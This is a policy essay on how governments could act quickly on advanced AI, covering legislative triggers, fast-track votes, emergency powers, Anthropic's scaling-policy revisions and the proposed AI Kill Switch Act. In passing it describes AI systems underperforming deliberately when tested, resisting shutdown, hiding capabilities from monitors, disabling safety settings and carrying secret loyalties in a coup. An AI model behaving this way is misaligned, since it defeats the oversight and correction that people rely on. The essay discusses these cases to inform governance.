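Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the public moving first. He gave this view in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), where he also put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. He worries that early rules would stay in place after people had learned they were aimed at the wrong problem. For example, a government might write rules against rogue AI when the real danger was a few companies with too much power. He makes exceptions for well-defined threats, and for transparency rules and whistleblower protections, which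 he thinks would help in almost any future.

Ball is right that a bad early law can be hard to remove. But reacting works only if a government can still repair the harm after noticing it. Chan and colleagues, who were not responding to Ball, point out that legal and physical safeguards can take years to build and would come too late if work started only once dangerous systems existed. They also want reporting requirements first, which is close to Ball's own exception for transparency. By Ball's standard, Congress did poorly in the autumn of 2026. In a September poll reported by AP, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and no law followed. Ball could answer that voters then had their say in November and that the next Congress can react, but this defence works only if a delay of many months does no lasting damage.

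### How to tell slowness from disagreement

Slowness, disagreement and poor preparation can all make a decision late, but they leave different evidence.

| What to look for | Slow procedures | Disagreement | Poor preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where proposals wait | In every queue, even when nobody objects | Where somebody can refuse | After the law has passed |
| When things finally move | After a fairly predictable time | After an election, a shock or a deal | When the standards and staff are ready |
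| What faster analysis and shorter deadlines change | Decisions come noticeably sooner | Very little | Laws pass sooner, but their duties still start late |

Congress's record on AI mostly matches the column for disagreement, and the AI Act shows signs of all three. Slow procedures probably explain more of the delay inside agencies, where approved work can wait unopposed for months, though even there the rules that industry fights hardest take the longest.

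The evidence that disagreement is the main obstacle, rather than slowness, comes from ordinary politics, which may be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. In calm times a blocked bill can wait for the next election. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a two-year delay would span twenty years of progress at the current pace, and even governments willing to act might not do so in time. Slowness could then become the main obstacle, though it isn't today.

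The next Congress offers a test of whether disagreement or slowness is holding up AI legislation. Thune told Axios in September that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). If Trump comes round and a serious bill passes within weeks, disagreement was the obstacle. If he and the leaders of both chambers all want a bill and it still takes a year and a half, slowness is the better explanation. A law passed within days of an AI disaster would also point to disagreement. Senator Mark Warner expects something like that, telling AP, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

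## Procedures agreed in advance: triggers and fast-track votes

Even a legislature that acts only after a disaster can decide in advance what it will do when one comes, or how quickly it will vote. It can do so by adopting a pre-agreed procedure, a rule that takes effect once a stated condition is met. This lets legislators go through the slow human steps while they have time, so that later they only have to apply the result.

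Suppose Congress passed a law requiring driverless trucks to leave mountain roads within seven days if they crash more than twice as often per mile as trucks with drivers. The crash rate is the trigger, and removing the trucks is the action. Trucking companies would dispute the figures, so the law has to name a body to certify them, such as the agency's statisticians. It also needs a default for what happens if nobody acts by the seventh day. A review within 60 days would let the companies argue that an unusual ice storm caused the crashes. A sunset clause would end the rule after five years unless Congress renewed it.

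The default determines who gains from delay. Hauliers gain from every postponed meeting if the trucks keep running until the agency signs an order, but they have a reason to press for a quick decision if the ban starts automatically on the seventh day.

This rule fixes the outcome. Congress could instead require both chambers to vote on a ban within ten days of the same crash rate being reached, but leave members free to reject it. Fixing the outcome saves more time, but it works only if the people who wrote the rule foresaw the situation well enough. Speeding up the vote leaves the decision with whoever is in office at the time. Either kind of rule leaves less to one person's judgement than a general crisis power, under which an official chooses the response.

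### Trade deals: a deadline and no amendments

The United States has had a fast-track vote for trade agreements, now called trade promotion authority, on and off since 1974. Other governments are reluctant to make concessions to a president if Congress can rewrite the deal afterwards, so Congress offered to vote on deals by a deadline and without changes if the president met conditions it had set.

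The timetable starts when the president submits a bill that would put the agreement into US law. According to *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements*, a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, committees can't amend the bill, and they lose control of it if they haven't sent it to the full chamber after 45 days on which their chamber meets. The chamber then has 15 more such days to hold a final vote, with at most 20 hours of debate and a simple majority needed to pass. Because debate is limited, the Senate doesn't need the 60 votes it normally takes to end one. Trade bills usually affect revenue, so the House has to go first, and the full timetable can take 90 meeting days. If each chamber met on 150 days a year, that would be about seven months.

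Congress can go much faster. It received the bill for the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) on December 13, 2019, and President Trump signed it on January 29, 2020. But much of the bargaining happened before Congress received the bill. The three countries had first signed the agreement more than a year earlier, and they spent part of that year renegotiating chapters that Congress wanted changed.

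Trade promotion authority is designed so that Congress deliberates before the president submits a trade bill. Congress writes its negotiating objectives into the statute, and the president must notify and consult its committees during the talks. The committees also usually hold a "mock markup", in which they amend a draft of the bill, though the president doesn't have to accept their changes. These early steps can be skipped under pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) notes that the text of the USMCA changed substantially after its first release, and that Congress neither received the new text before the bill arrived nor held a mock markup on it.

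In return for speed, members give up amendments, committees give up the power to keep the bill from a floor vote, and the Senate minority gives up the filibuster. Critics object that trade agreements now cover much more than trade and deserve ordinary debate.

Each chamber can also set aside its deadline, because it makes its own rules and can change them. In April 2008 the House suspended the timetable for an agreement with Colombia, which Congress approved only in 2011. Even so, the Congressional Research Service reported in 2022 that Congress had eventually approved every agreement submitted under the procedure. The authority expired in July 2021, and the Biden administration had not asked for a new one by then.

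A similar rule could have settled part of the argument about AI bills in the autumn of 2026. Don Beyer said that several had enough support and blamed the leadership for the lack of a vote. Under the trade procedure, any member of the House can move to take up the bill, so the Speaker can't block it by leaving it off the schedule. However, the deadlines start running only when the president submits a bill, and Trump was calling the issue a "hoax", so an AI fast track would need a trigger that doesn't depend on the president.

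### Base closures: a list that stands unless Congress rejects it

Members of Congress can agree that the military has too many bases and still fight to keep the one in their own district. In 1977, after large closures in the 1960s and 1970s, Congress required lengthy studies before the Pentagon could close a major base, and opponents could challenge the studies in court. The law effectively stopped large closures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019). Opponents used the slow steps to block closures, which is one reason it can be hard to tell whether a delay comes from slow procedure or from disagreement.

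Starting in 1988, Congress tried procedures for closing military bases that made it harder for its own members to block closures. In the version it settled on, the law sets the process and requires published criteria. For the 2005 round, Congress also wrote into the law that military value took priority over savings. The Secretary of Defense proposes a list of bases to close. An independent commission then holds open hearings, visits the bases and can change the list, while the Government Accountability Office checks the Pentagon's data. The president must accept the whole list or send it back. If he forwards it to Congress, the closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the whole list within 45 days.

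That default is hard to overturn because Congress can reject the list only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The president has already accepted the list, so opponents will probably need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

In 2005 the Pentagon's list was due around May 16 and the commission's version by September 8, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Bush sent the commission's version to Congress on September 15, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report (2005), and Representative Ray LaHood introduced a resolution to reject it five days later. The House voted it down in October. The decision took about five months from the first list, but the planning before it can take up to four years and the closures after it up to six. The 2005 round took about ten years in all.

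Pentagon officials estimated that the five rounds together saved $12 billion a year, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon Must Follow Lengthy Process to Shutter Bases, Cut Excess Military Infrastructure* (2014). The savings were uneven, and the 2005 commission complained that some of the Pentagon's proposals would never pay for themselves.

The people near a military base threatened with closure got a hearing and a visit, but their representative lost the chance to save it by trading votes. In exchange, Congress debated the criteria before anyone knew which bases would be on the list. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that almost everyone might agree today that no small group should be able to seize control of the government, but that this agreement will weaken once it becomes clear who stands to gain.

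The procedure suits disputes in which most people share a goal but each wants the losses to fall on someone else. Disputes over AI law are often about the goal, such as whether federal rules should override stricter state ones, and an all-or-nothing list wouldn't resolve that. Congress has been wary of the procedure even for closing military bases. The authority lapsed in April 2006, and by 2019 Congress had not authorised another round.

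### Temporary protection: a rule that waited two decades

The European Union adopted its Temporary Protection Directive in July 2001, after wars in the Western Balkans drove large numbers of people from their homes. If a "mass influx" of displaced people arrives, the directive lets the Council of member governments grant all of them protection at once without examining each case. Governments first used the directive on March 4, 2022, eight days after Russia invaded Ukraine. About 2.3 million people had registered by late April, according to provisional figures.

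The directive laid down how governments start, extend and end the protection, and what rights people receive, according to the EUAA, the EU's asylum agency. Governments had debated these rules in advance. The rules removed the individual examination that an asylum seeker normally gets, although people under temporary protection can still apply for asylum. In 2022 governments still had to decide whom to cover. The groups listed by EMN Ireland, a migration research body, include Ukrainians who lived in Ukraine on or before the day of the invasion and people from elsewhere who already had refugee-type protection there. The directive does not bind Denmark, which passed a similar law, according to the Migration Policy Centre.

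The Temporary Protection Directive gives no number of arrivals that counts as a mass influx. Governments did not activate it in 2015, when more than a million people reached Europe, many of them fleeing the war in Syria. The governments that decide whether there is a mass influx would also have to house the people arriving, which gives them a reason not to declare one. In 2022 they wanted to help, and they voted unanimously to activate the directive. *Reasons for the Activation of the Temporary Protection Directive in 2022* (Ciger, 2022) is subtitled "A Tale of Double Standards". The directive sped up action only when governments already wanted to act.

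| Part | Trade promotion authority | Base closures | Temporary protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | President submits a bill | President accepts the commission's list | Mass influx of displaced people |
| Who certifies | Congress, which can withdraw the fast track if the president ignored its conditions | Independent commission, with audited data | Council, on a proposal from the European Commission |
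| Action | Vote without amendments | Close the listed bases | Protect people without examining each case |
| If nobody acts | The agreement does not take effect | The closures go ahead | No protection under the directive |
| Review | Either chamber can change its rules | Congress can reject the whole list within 45 days | Council can extend or end the protection |
| Sunset | Expired in July 2021 | Expired in April 2006 | None for the directive; each use starts with one year |

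Some treaties use the same kind of default as base closures, so that an amendment binds every party that doesn't object in time.

### Triggers proposed for AI

In AI policy, the usual form of a trigger is an "if-then commitment". Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. If a model gains a specified dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a chemical weapon, its developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay the model. Earlier that year, in the journal *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for government policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. They also wanted the requirements to relax automatically if progress slowed.

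MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger with no action attached. They worry that if every advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They propose agreeing now on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers.

Whether AI already does 50% of research labour depends on what counts as labour. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. But AI did only 26% of its research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Anthropic is well past 50% by the first measure and about halfway there by the second. A government that wrote "50% of research labour" into law without specifying the measure would face a dispute when it needed a quick answer.

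Chan and colleagues want governments to collect two kinds of evidence that an explosion is starting. One is how much of the research AI does, such as the fraction of research contributions AI systems produce. The other is how fast AI is improving, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the computation needed for the same result. Most of this data exists only inside the companies. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't say which indicators to report, so no outside body could currently certify reliably that a trigger based on this evidence had been met.

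Whoever certifies the trigger would have considerable power. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except a favoured one. The base-closure process suggests a partial answer. A commission independent of the official who proposes the list reviews it in open hearings, and outside auditors check the official's data.

### What Anthropic did when its trigger became costly

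Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a stated level of capability. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

The policy worked while its demands were manageable. In May 2025 the company turned on its third level of safeguards, which includes software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The company says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards faster. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

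Deciding whether a model had passed a threshold turned out to be harder than expected, so certifying a trigger can itself be slow. Anthropic (2026) writes that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily show that the risk is low, but that passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

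The higher levels would also have been far more expensive. They called for protection against theft by the most capable states, which a RAND report that Anthropic cites described as "currently not possible". On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the policy without the pledge to pause. The new version lists what the company will do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so the company dropped the pledge before it had to pause.

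Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to be free. But if a company can drop a promise once it sees what it would have to give up to keep it, outsiders can't rely on the promise when they need it most.

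Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at GovAI, defend the change in part. They already thought a real pause was unlikely, and they note that an escape clause in a footnote had made the pledge conditional. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from declaring a threshold crossed, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a strong signal to governments, stronger than a report that admits high risk.

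In the July 2026 version, Anthropic makes a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk but has not yet matched them itself. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies. It has also repeatedly revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

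Anthropic chose the trigger, decides whether a model has crossed it, pays for the response and can rewrite the rule. Congress could give these jobs to different bodies. A law would also bind competitors, which would address Anthropic's main reason for backing out.

### How often a trigger would misfire

Even an honest certifier with a good test will make mistakes. Suppose that an agency tests the leading AI models once a month, and that the test wrongly reports a crossing 2% of the time. If q is that rate and n is the number of tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

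1 − (1 − q)^n

A monthly test with a 2% false-alarm rate has a 38% chance (1 − 0.98^24) of raising at least one false alarm over two years. If each alarm halted all training of advanced models, companies would face the same chance of an unnecessary halt, and governments might soon start to ignore the alarm.

The agency could require two positive readings in a row. The probability of two false readings in a given pair of months is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500, which lowers the chance of a false alarm over two years to 0.9%. With a perfectly sensitive test, waiting for the second reading delays the trigger by a month, during which a capability that doubles every four months grows by 19%.

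Requiring two positive tests in a row causes a longer delay if the test can miss a real crossing. If the test detects a crossing 90% of the time, the agency needs 1.1 tests on average to get one positive and 2.3 to get two in a row. Near the threshold, the test might detect it only 60% of the time. The agency then needs 1.7 tests on average for one positive and 4.4 for two in a row, so the stricter rule adds almost three months, during which the capability grows by about 60%.

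The false-alarm figure also assumes that the errors are independent. If a badly written question causes a false reading in March, it may well cause another in April. If a false reading has a 50% chance of repeating the next month, the chance of a false alarm over two years rises from 0.9% to about 11%. The agency could do better by having a second team run a different test in the same month, which costs money but adds no delay. Two different tests can still share a flaw, for example if the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

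How sure the agency should be depends on what the trigger does. If it only requires companies to report more or admit outside inspectors, one reading is enough, because a false alarm does little harm. A halt to training needs stronger evidence. A law could require reporting after the first reading and a halt after the second, so that officials learn more during the month they wait.

### Whether earlier voters may bind later ones

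The main democratic objection to a trigger that fixes the outcome is that it may bind voters who never approved it. The legislators who wrote it may have lost their seats, and none of them had seen the situation they were deciding about. This matters more for AI than for refugees. The 2001 directive still fitted in 2022 because war displaced people in much the same way, but rules based on the amount of computation used in training began to miss some powerful systems within a few years.

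A defender can reply that all laws bind people who didn't vote for them, and that legislators debated this one openly, had time to hear objections, and can repeal it. The case for a law passed in a panic, or for a president acting alone, is much weaker.

The reply is strong on debate but weaker on repeal, because repeal requires every veto player to agree. In the earlier example of rules ranked from 0 to 10, the House most wanted a 7, the Senate a 5 and the president a 3. With current law at 2, the president would accept nothing above 4. Suppose a trigger passed years before moves the law to 6. The Senate and the president would both prefer a 5, but the House would refuse, since 6 is closer to what it wants. The president, who could have blocked a 6 before the trigger, now needs the House's agreement to loosen the law.

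Congress could answer much of this objection by fixing the outcome for only a short time. A trigger could halt the training of the most advanced models for 60 days and require both chambers to vote within that period on whether to extend the halt, without amendments or a Senate filibuster. The earlier legislators would then bind the later ones for only two months. The halt would lapse if the vote failed, and the president could still veto an extension, so opponents would only have to wait. But the current Congress would have to vote in public, with the evidence in front of it, when it might otherwise have been in recess.

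## Emergency powers delegated to officials

A trigger can deal only with dangers that legislators described beforehand. For other dangers, Congress can pass a statute that lets an official or agency decide that an emergency exists and act on that judgement, subject to later checks. This power is called delegated emergency authority.

Under the crash-rate trigger, driverless trucks leave mountain roads when statisticians certify that the crash rate has reached a set level. Under an emergency power, the Secretary of Transportation could remove them after one bad crash, or before any crash, if she judged them dangerous. Her department already has a similar power over ordinary trucks. It can order a vehicle or a whole company off the road at once if a safety violation creates an "imminent hazard", but it must offer a review within ten days.

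Emergency powers suit AI because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. But the official who decides whether there is an emergency may gain power by declaring one, so it matters who can overrule her and how soon.

### How American emergencies begin and carry on

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares a national emergency gains powers granted in many other statutes. Congress passed the Act after a Senate committee studying President Truman's 1950 emergency found that four old emergencies were still in force. The Act made each emergency lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. It also required both chambers to meet every six months to consider ending the emergency, and let them end it by a vote that did not need the president's signature.

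That last provision was a legislative veto, which lets Congress, or part of it, cancel an executive action by vote. The Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a former student whose deportation the House had voted to allow after the Attorney General suspended it. It ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, points out that Congress lost similar checks on war powers and arms sales.

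Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to comply with the ruling. To end an emergency, Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president who declared the emergency can veto. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had declined to fund. Congress voted twice to end it, according to the watchdog group POGO, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The first override attempt failed in the House, where the 248 to 181 vote in favor was 38 votes short of two thirds.

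By February 2025, members of Congress had submitted 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and one had become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). President Biden signed it in 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency a month before he planned to end it himself. The Act gives each chamber 15 days for committee review and three more for the full chamber to act, so both chambers could finish in 36 days. But the Act has no means of enforcing these deadlines, and Congress has usually followed other procedures.

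The six-month reviews have worked less well. A Senate committee met twice in 1980 to review the emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting until a member introduced a resolution in the Congress of 2005–2006. The Iranian emergency, the oldest of more than 40 that POGO counted, is still in force after 47 years, long enough for more than 90 reviews. Most of these emergencies keep sanctions on foreign governments and individuals in place, so their age is weak evidence of abuse, but it does show that presidents can renew an emergency with almost no effort.

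Agencies have a smaller emergency power of their own. The Administrative Procedure Act lets them skip public notice and comment for "good cause", when those steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Many then ask for comments after the rule has taken effect. In a 2012 report on rules from 2003 to 2010, the Government Accountability Office found that agencies had done this for 77 major rules in its sample. For 26 of the 77, about a third, the agency never responded to the comments or issued a follow-up rule.

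Congress tightened the emergency lending power of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, after seeing it in use. Since 1932 the Fed has been able to lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In September 2008 it used this power to lend up to $85 billion to a single insurer, AIG. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred it from rescuing individual firms. Emergency loans now have to come from programmes open to a broad class of borrowers, the Treasury Secretary has to approve each programme, and the Fed has to report to Congress within seven days.

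The Federal Reserve still acted quickly under these limits, announcing six emergency programmes between March 17 and March 23, 2020, as markets seized up. But the pandemic hit whole markets at once, which suited the new rules. Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who managed the 2008 crisis, have argued that the limits would hurt in a crisis that starts with one failing firm.

### What the Supreme Court decided about tariffs

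The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives presidents most of the powers they use in declared emergencies. It lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad by blocking or "regulating" imports and other dealings in foreign property. In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over trade deficits and set a tariff of at least 10% on imports from nearly every country.

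On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, and that Congress mentions tariffs expressly when it delegates the power to impose them. The Court did not decide whether drugs or trade deficits were real emergencies.

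Chief Justice John Roberts went further and applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. He found no exception for emergency statutes, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

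A president who wanted to stop an American company from training a dangerous model would have a weak legal case under the 1977 Act, because the threat would come mainly from inside the country and the power he claimed would be new. He would also face well-funded opponents. A post on Notice & Comment notes that powerful domestic plaintiffs such as TikTok can mount legal challenges that most foreign targets of sanctions cannot.

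The case also shows how slowly courts check emergency powers. The final ruling came 384 days after the first tariff announcement. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs earlier but left them in force during the appeals, and the government collected more than $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours of the final ruling, Trump imposed replacement tariffs under another statute, which caps them at 15% and 150 days. An AI developer under an unlawful shutdown order could win in court after a year but by then be far behind its competitors.

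### The case for letting the executive lead

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, think that legislatures and courts will always respond late in a crisis, and that the law should accept this. *The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that crises call for quick decisions based on secret or fast-changing information. The president has agencies that collect this information and a hierarchy that can act within hours, while legislators have to bargain first and judges have to wait for a lawsuit. Legislators and judges also know less than the president, so they usually defer to him. Posner and Vermeule conclude that statutes like the National Emergencies Act barely constrain presidents. They think the checks that work are political, because a president needs votes, public support and a reputation for acting in good faith.

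The history of the National Emergencies Act supports their view that the law is weak, but their account of Congress is harder to accept. One of their main cases is the bank rescue of 2008, when Treasury Secretary Paulson asked for $700 billion in a three-page proposal that would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions. The House voted down a revised bill on September 29. The law that passed on October 3 released the money in stages and created bodies to oversee it. Congress deferred on the amount, but within 13 days of the proposal it also added checks that the executive had not wanted.

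In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposes a schedule that lets the executive act first but has the legislature decide whether emergency powers continue. The president acts alone for a week or two, and then needs a majority in the legislature to continue for two months. The next two months require 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%.

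Suppose Trump declared an AI emergency on January 4, 2027, and this schedule applied to both chambers. Republicans will have about 173 seats in the House and 44 in the Senate. If every member votes and all Republicans support him, he needs this many Democrats:

| Date | Share needed | House votes | Democrats needed in the House | Senate votes | Democrats needed in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
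| January 4 | President alone | – | – | – | – |
| January 11 | Majority | 218 | 45 | 51 | 7 |
| March 11 | 60% | 261 | 88 | 60 | 16 |
| May 11 | 70% | 305 | 132 | 70 | 26 |
| July 11, then every two months | 80% | 348 | 175 | 80 | 36 |

By July the president would need the support of two thirds of his Democratic opponents in the House to continue the emergency, and any 88 representatives or 21 senators could end it. Under current law, he could continue it without a vote in Congress until January 2028 and then renew it himself.

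Ackerman wants the vote threshold to rise because he thinks legislators are frightened at first and then get used to the emergency. He also wants opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee it, and to see the secret evidence. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the rising threshold. A state of emergency there lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, first by a majority and later by 60%.

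France's experience is a problem for Ackerman's plan. After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency, and parliament extended it six times. The lower house passed the first extension by 551 votes to 6, and the one after the July 2016 attack in Nice by 489 to 26. Both majorities exceeded 80% of the chamber's 577 seats, the highest threshold in Ackerman's plan, so the plan would not have blocked either extension. The emergency ended after nearly two years, when a new anti-terrorism law made versions of some of its powers permanent.

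AI raises a different difficulty because the danger may last longer than six months. A dangerous capability does not go away once somebody has discovered how to build it, and a fifth of either chamber could end the controls even if everyone else wanted to keep them. Ackerman answers that legislators will have had six months to write an ordinary law by then. That may expect too much of Congress, which passed no major AI safety law in 2026 despite a good deal of alarm. A statute could reduce the problem by letting a shutdown lapse on his schedule while allowing a simple majority to continue reporting and inspection.

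### What emergencies do to democracies

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared periods with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency. If the normal risk in a given year were 4%, it would rise to 7%.

The emergency probably doesn't cause all of this. A war or an economic collapse can weaken a democracy and also lead its government to declare an emergency. Leaders who already want more power also have a reason to declare one. The sample also includes many young democracies. Posner and Vermeule think Americans exaggerate the danger of dictatorship, because rich and long-established democracies have rarely fallen to it.

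In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied natural disasters, which governments do not choose. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and some give the executive much more power than others. After adjusting for the severity of each disaster, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. The result on deaths surprised them, and they favour the explanation that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

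Countries do not adopt constitutions at random, so the finding may arise because badly governed states have stronger emergency clauses. Still, it counts against the practical part of Posner and Vermeule's argument. They expect a freer executive to handle crises better, and in this data it did not.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would create an emergency power specifically for AI. It covers systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down.

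The bill also has the secretary consider requiring companies to be able to take gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, cutting its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending it, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. These measures would match the severity and immediacy of the risk, and the secretary would have to consider whether they could disrupt critical infrastructure.

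The emergency power itself starts when the secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of incident:

- A person or system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
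- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary could then order any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model and its records, and notify users where it could. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the government would have no switch of its own. A company that objects would have 48 hours to petition the secretary, and the petition would be denied if the secretary did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force while the petition was pending. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. The yearly total is far more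 than the smallest covered company earns from its system, but only about 15% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion.

The list of incidents excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, which, as Broadband Breakfast points out, began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. But the list is otherwise very broad. A coding agent that switches off a safety setting to finish a routine task would seem to count as a loss of control, so an official looking for a pretext to use these powers would probably find one at every large developer.

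The secretary also has to wait until an incident "has occurred". A summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the power more broadly than the bill's text does, as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Having to wait makes it harder to invent a pretext for using the power, but the government could not act on a danger it saw coming. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time if AI agents are spreading through other people's computers. The FRONTIER Act, the broader House bill on advanced AI, would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development of AI over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

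An order under the Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date. The secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and requires no vote. The officials the secretary must consult serve the same president, so they provide expertise but little independence.

The bill's prospects improved in November 2026, though it was still in committee. Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking House post that month, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before new members arrive in January. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also backs a kill switch. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in October that both men oppose slowing AI development, so they see the switch as a substitute for a general slowdown.

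### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models under the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, including by accessing the source code. If it has a serious and substantiated concern about a Europe-wide risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

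The Commission can use these ordinary regulatory powers without declaring an emergency, and it can act on a risk before any incident. But it has to gather evidence first and may open a structured dialogue with the company before requiring anything, so it will probably move more slowly than an American secretary with the power to order a shutdown. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

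Neither power clearly covers AI that a company uses only for its own research, which is the kind of use an intelligence explosion would depend on. The Commission's strongest measures concern a model's place on the market, and the Kill Switch Act applies to companies that sell access to their systems.

### A favoured company and an obedient state

Chan and colleagues warned that a government could favour one company. This is easier with an emergency power than with a trigger, because the official chooses which companies to target as well as when to act. Suppose three developers are equally advanced, all have had minor incidents, and their systems' capabilities double every four months. If the secretary shuts down two of them for 60 days, the third will then have systems about 40% more capable than theirs. It would keep that lead even if a court later found the orders unlawful.

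Presidents sometimes intervene in the affairs of individual companies. According to Lau and colleagues, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors in November 2026 to reinstate the chief executive who had resigned days earlier, and the board did so.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more serious danger. In the past, a leader who wanted to seize power needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police and civil servants, who could stop him by refusing. AI that does their work could remove that check. The paper identifies three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could deploy AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that other institutions later use. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at weapons design,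 strategy or hacking.

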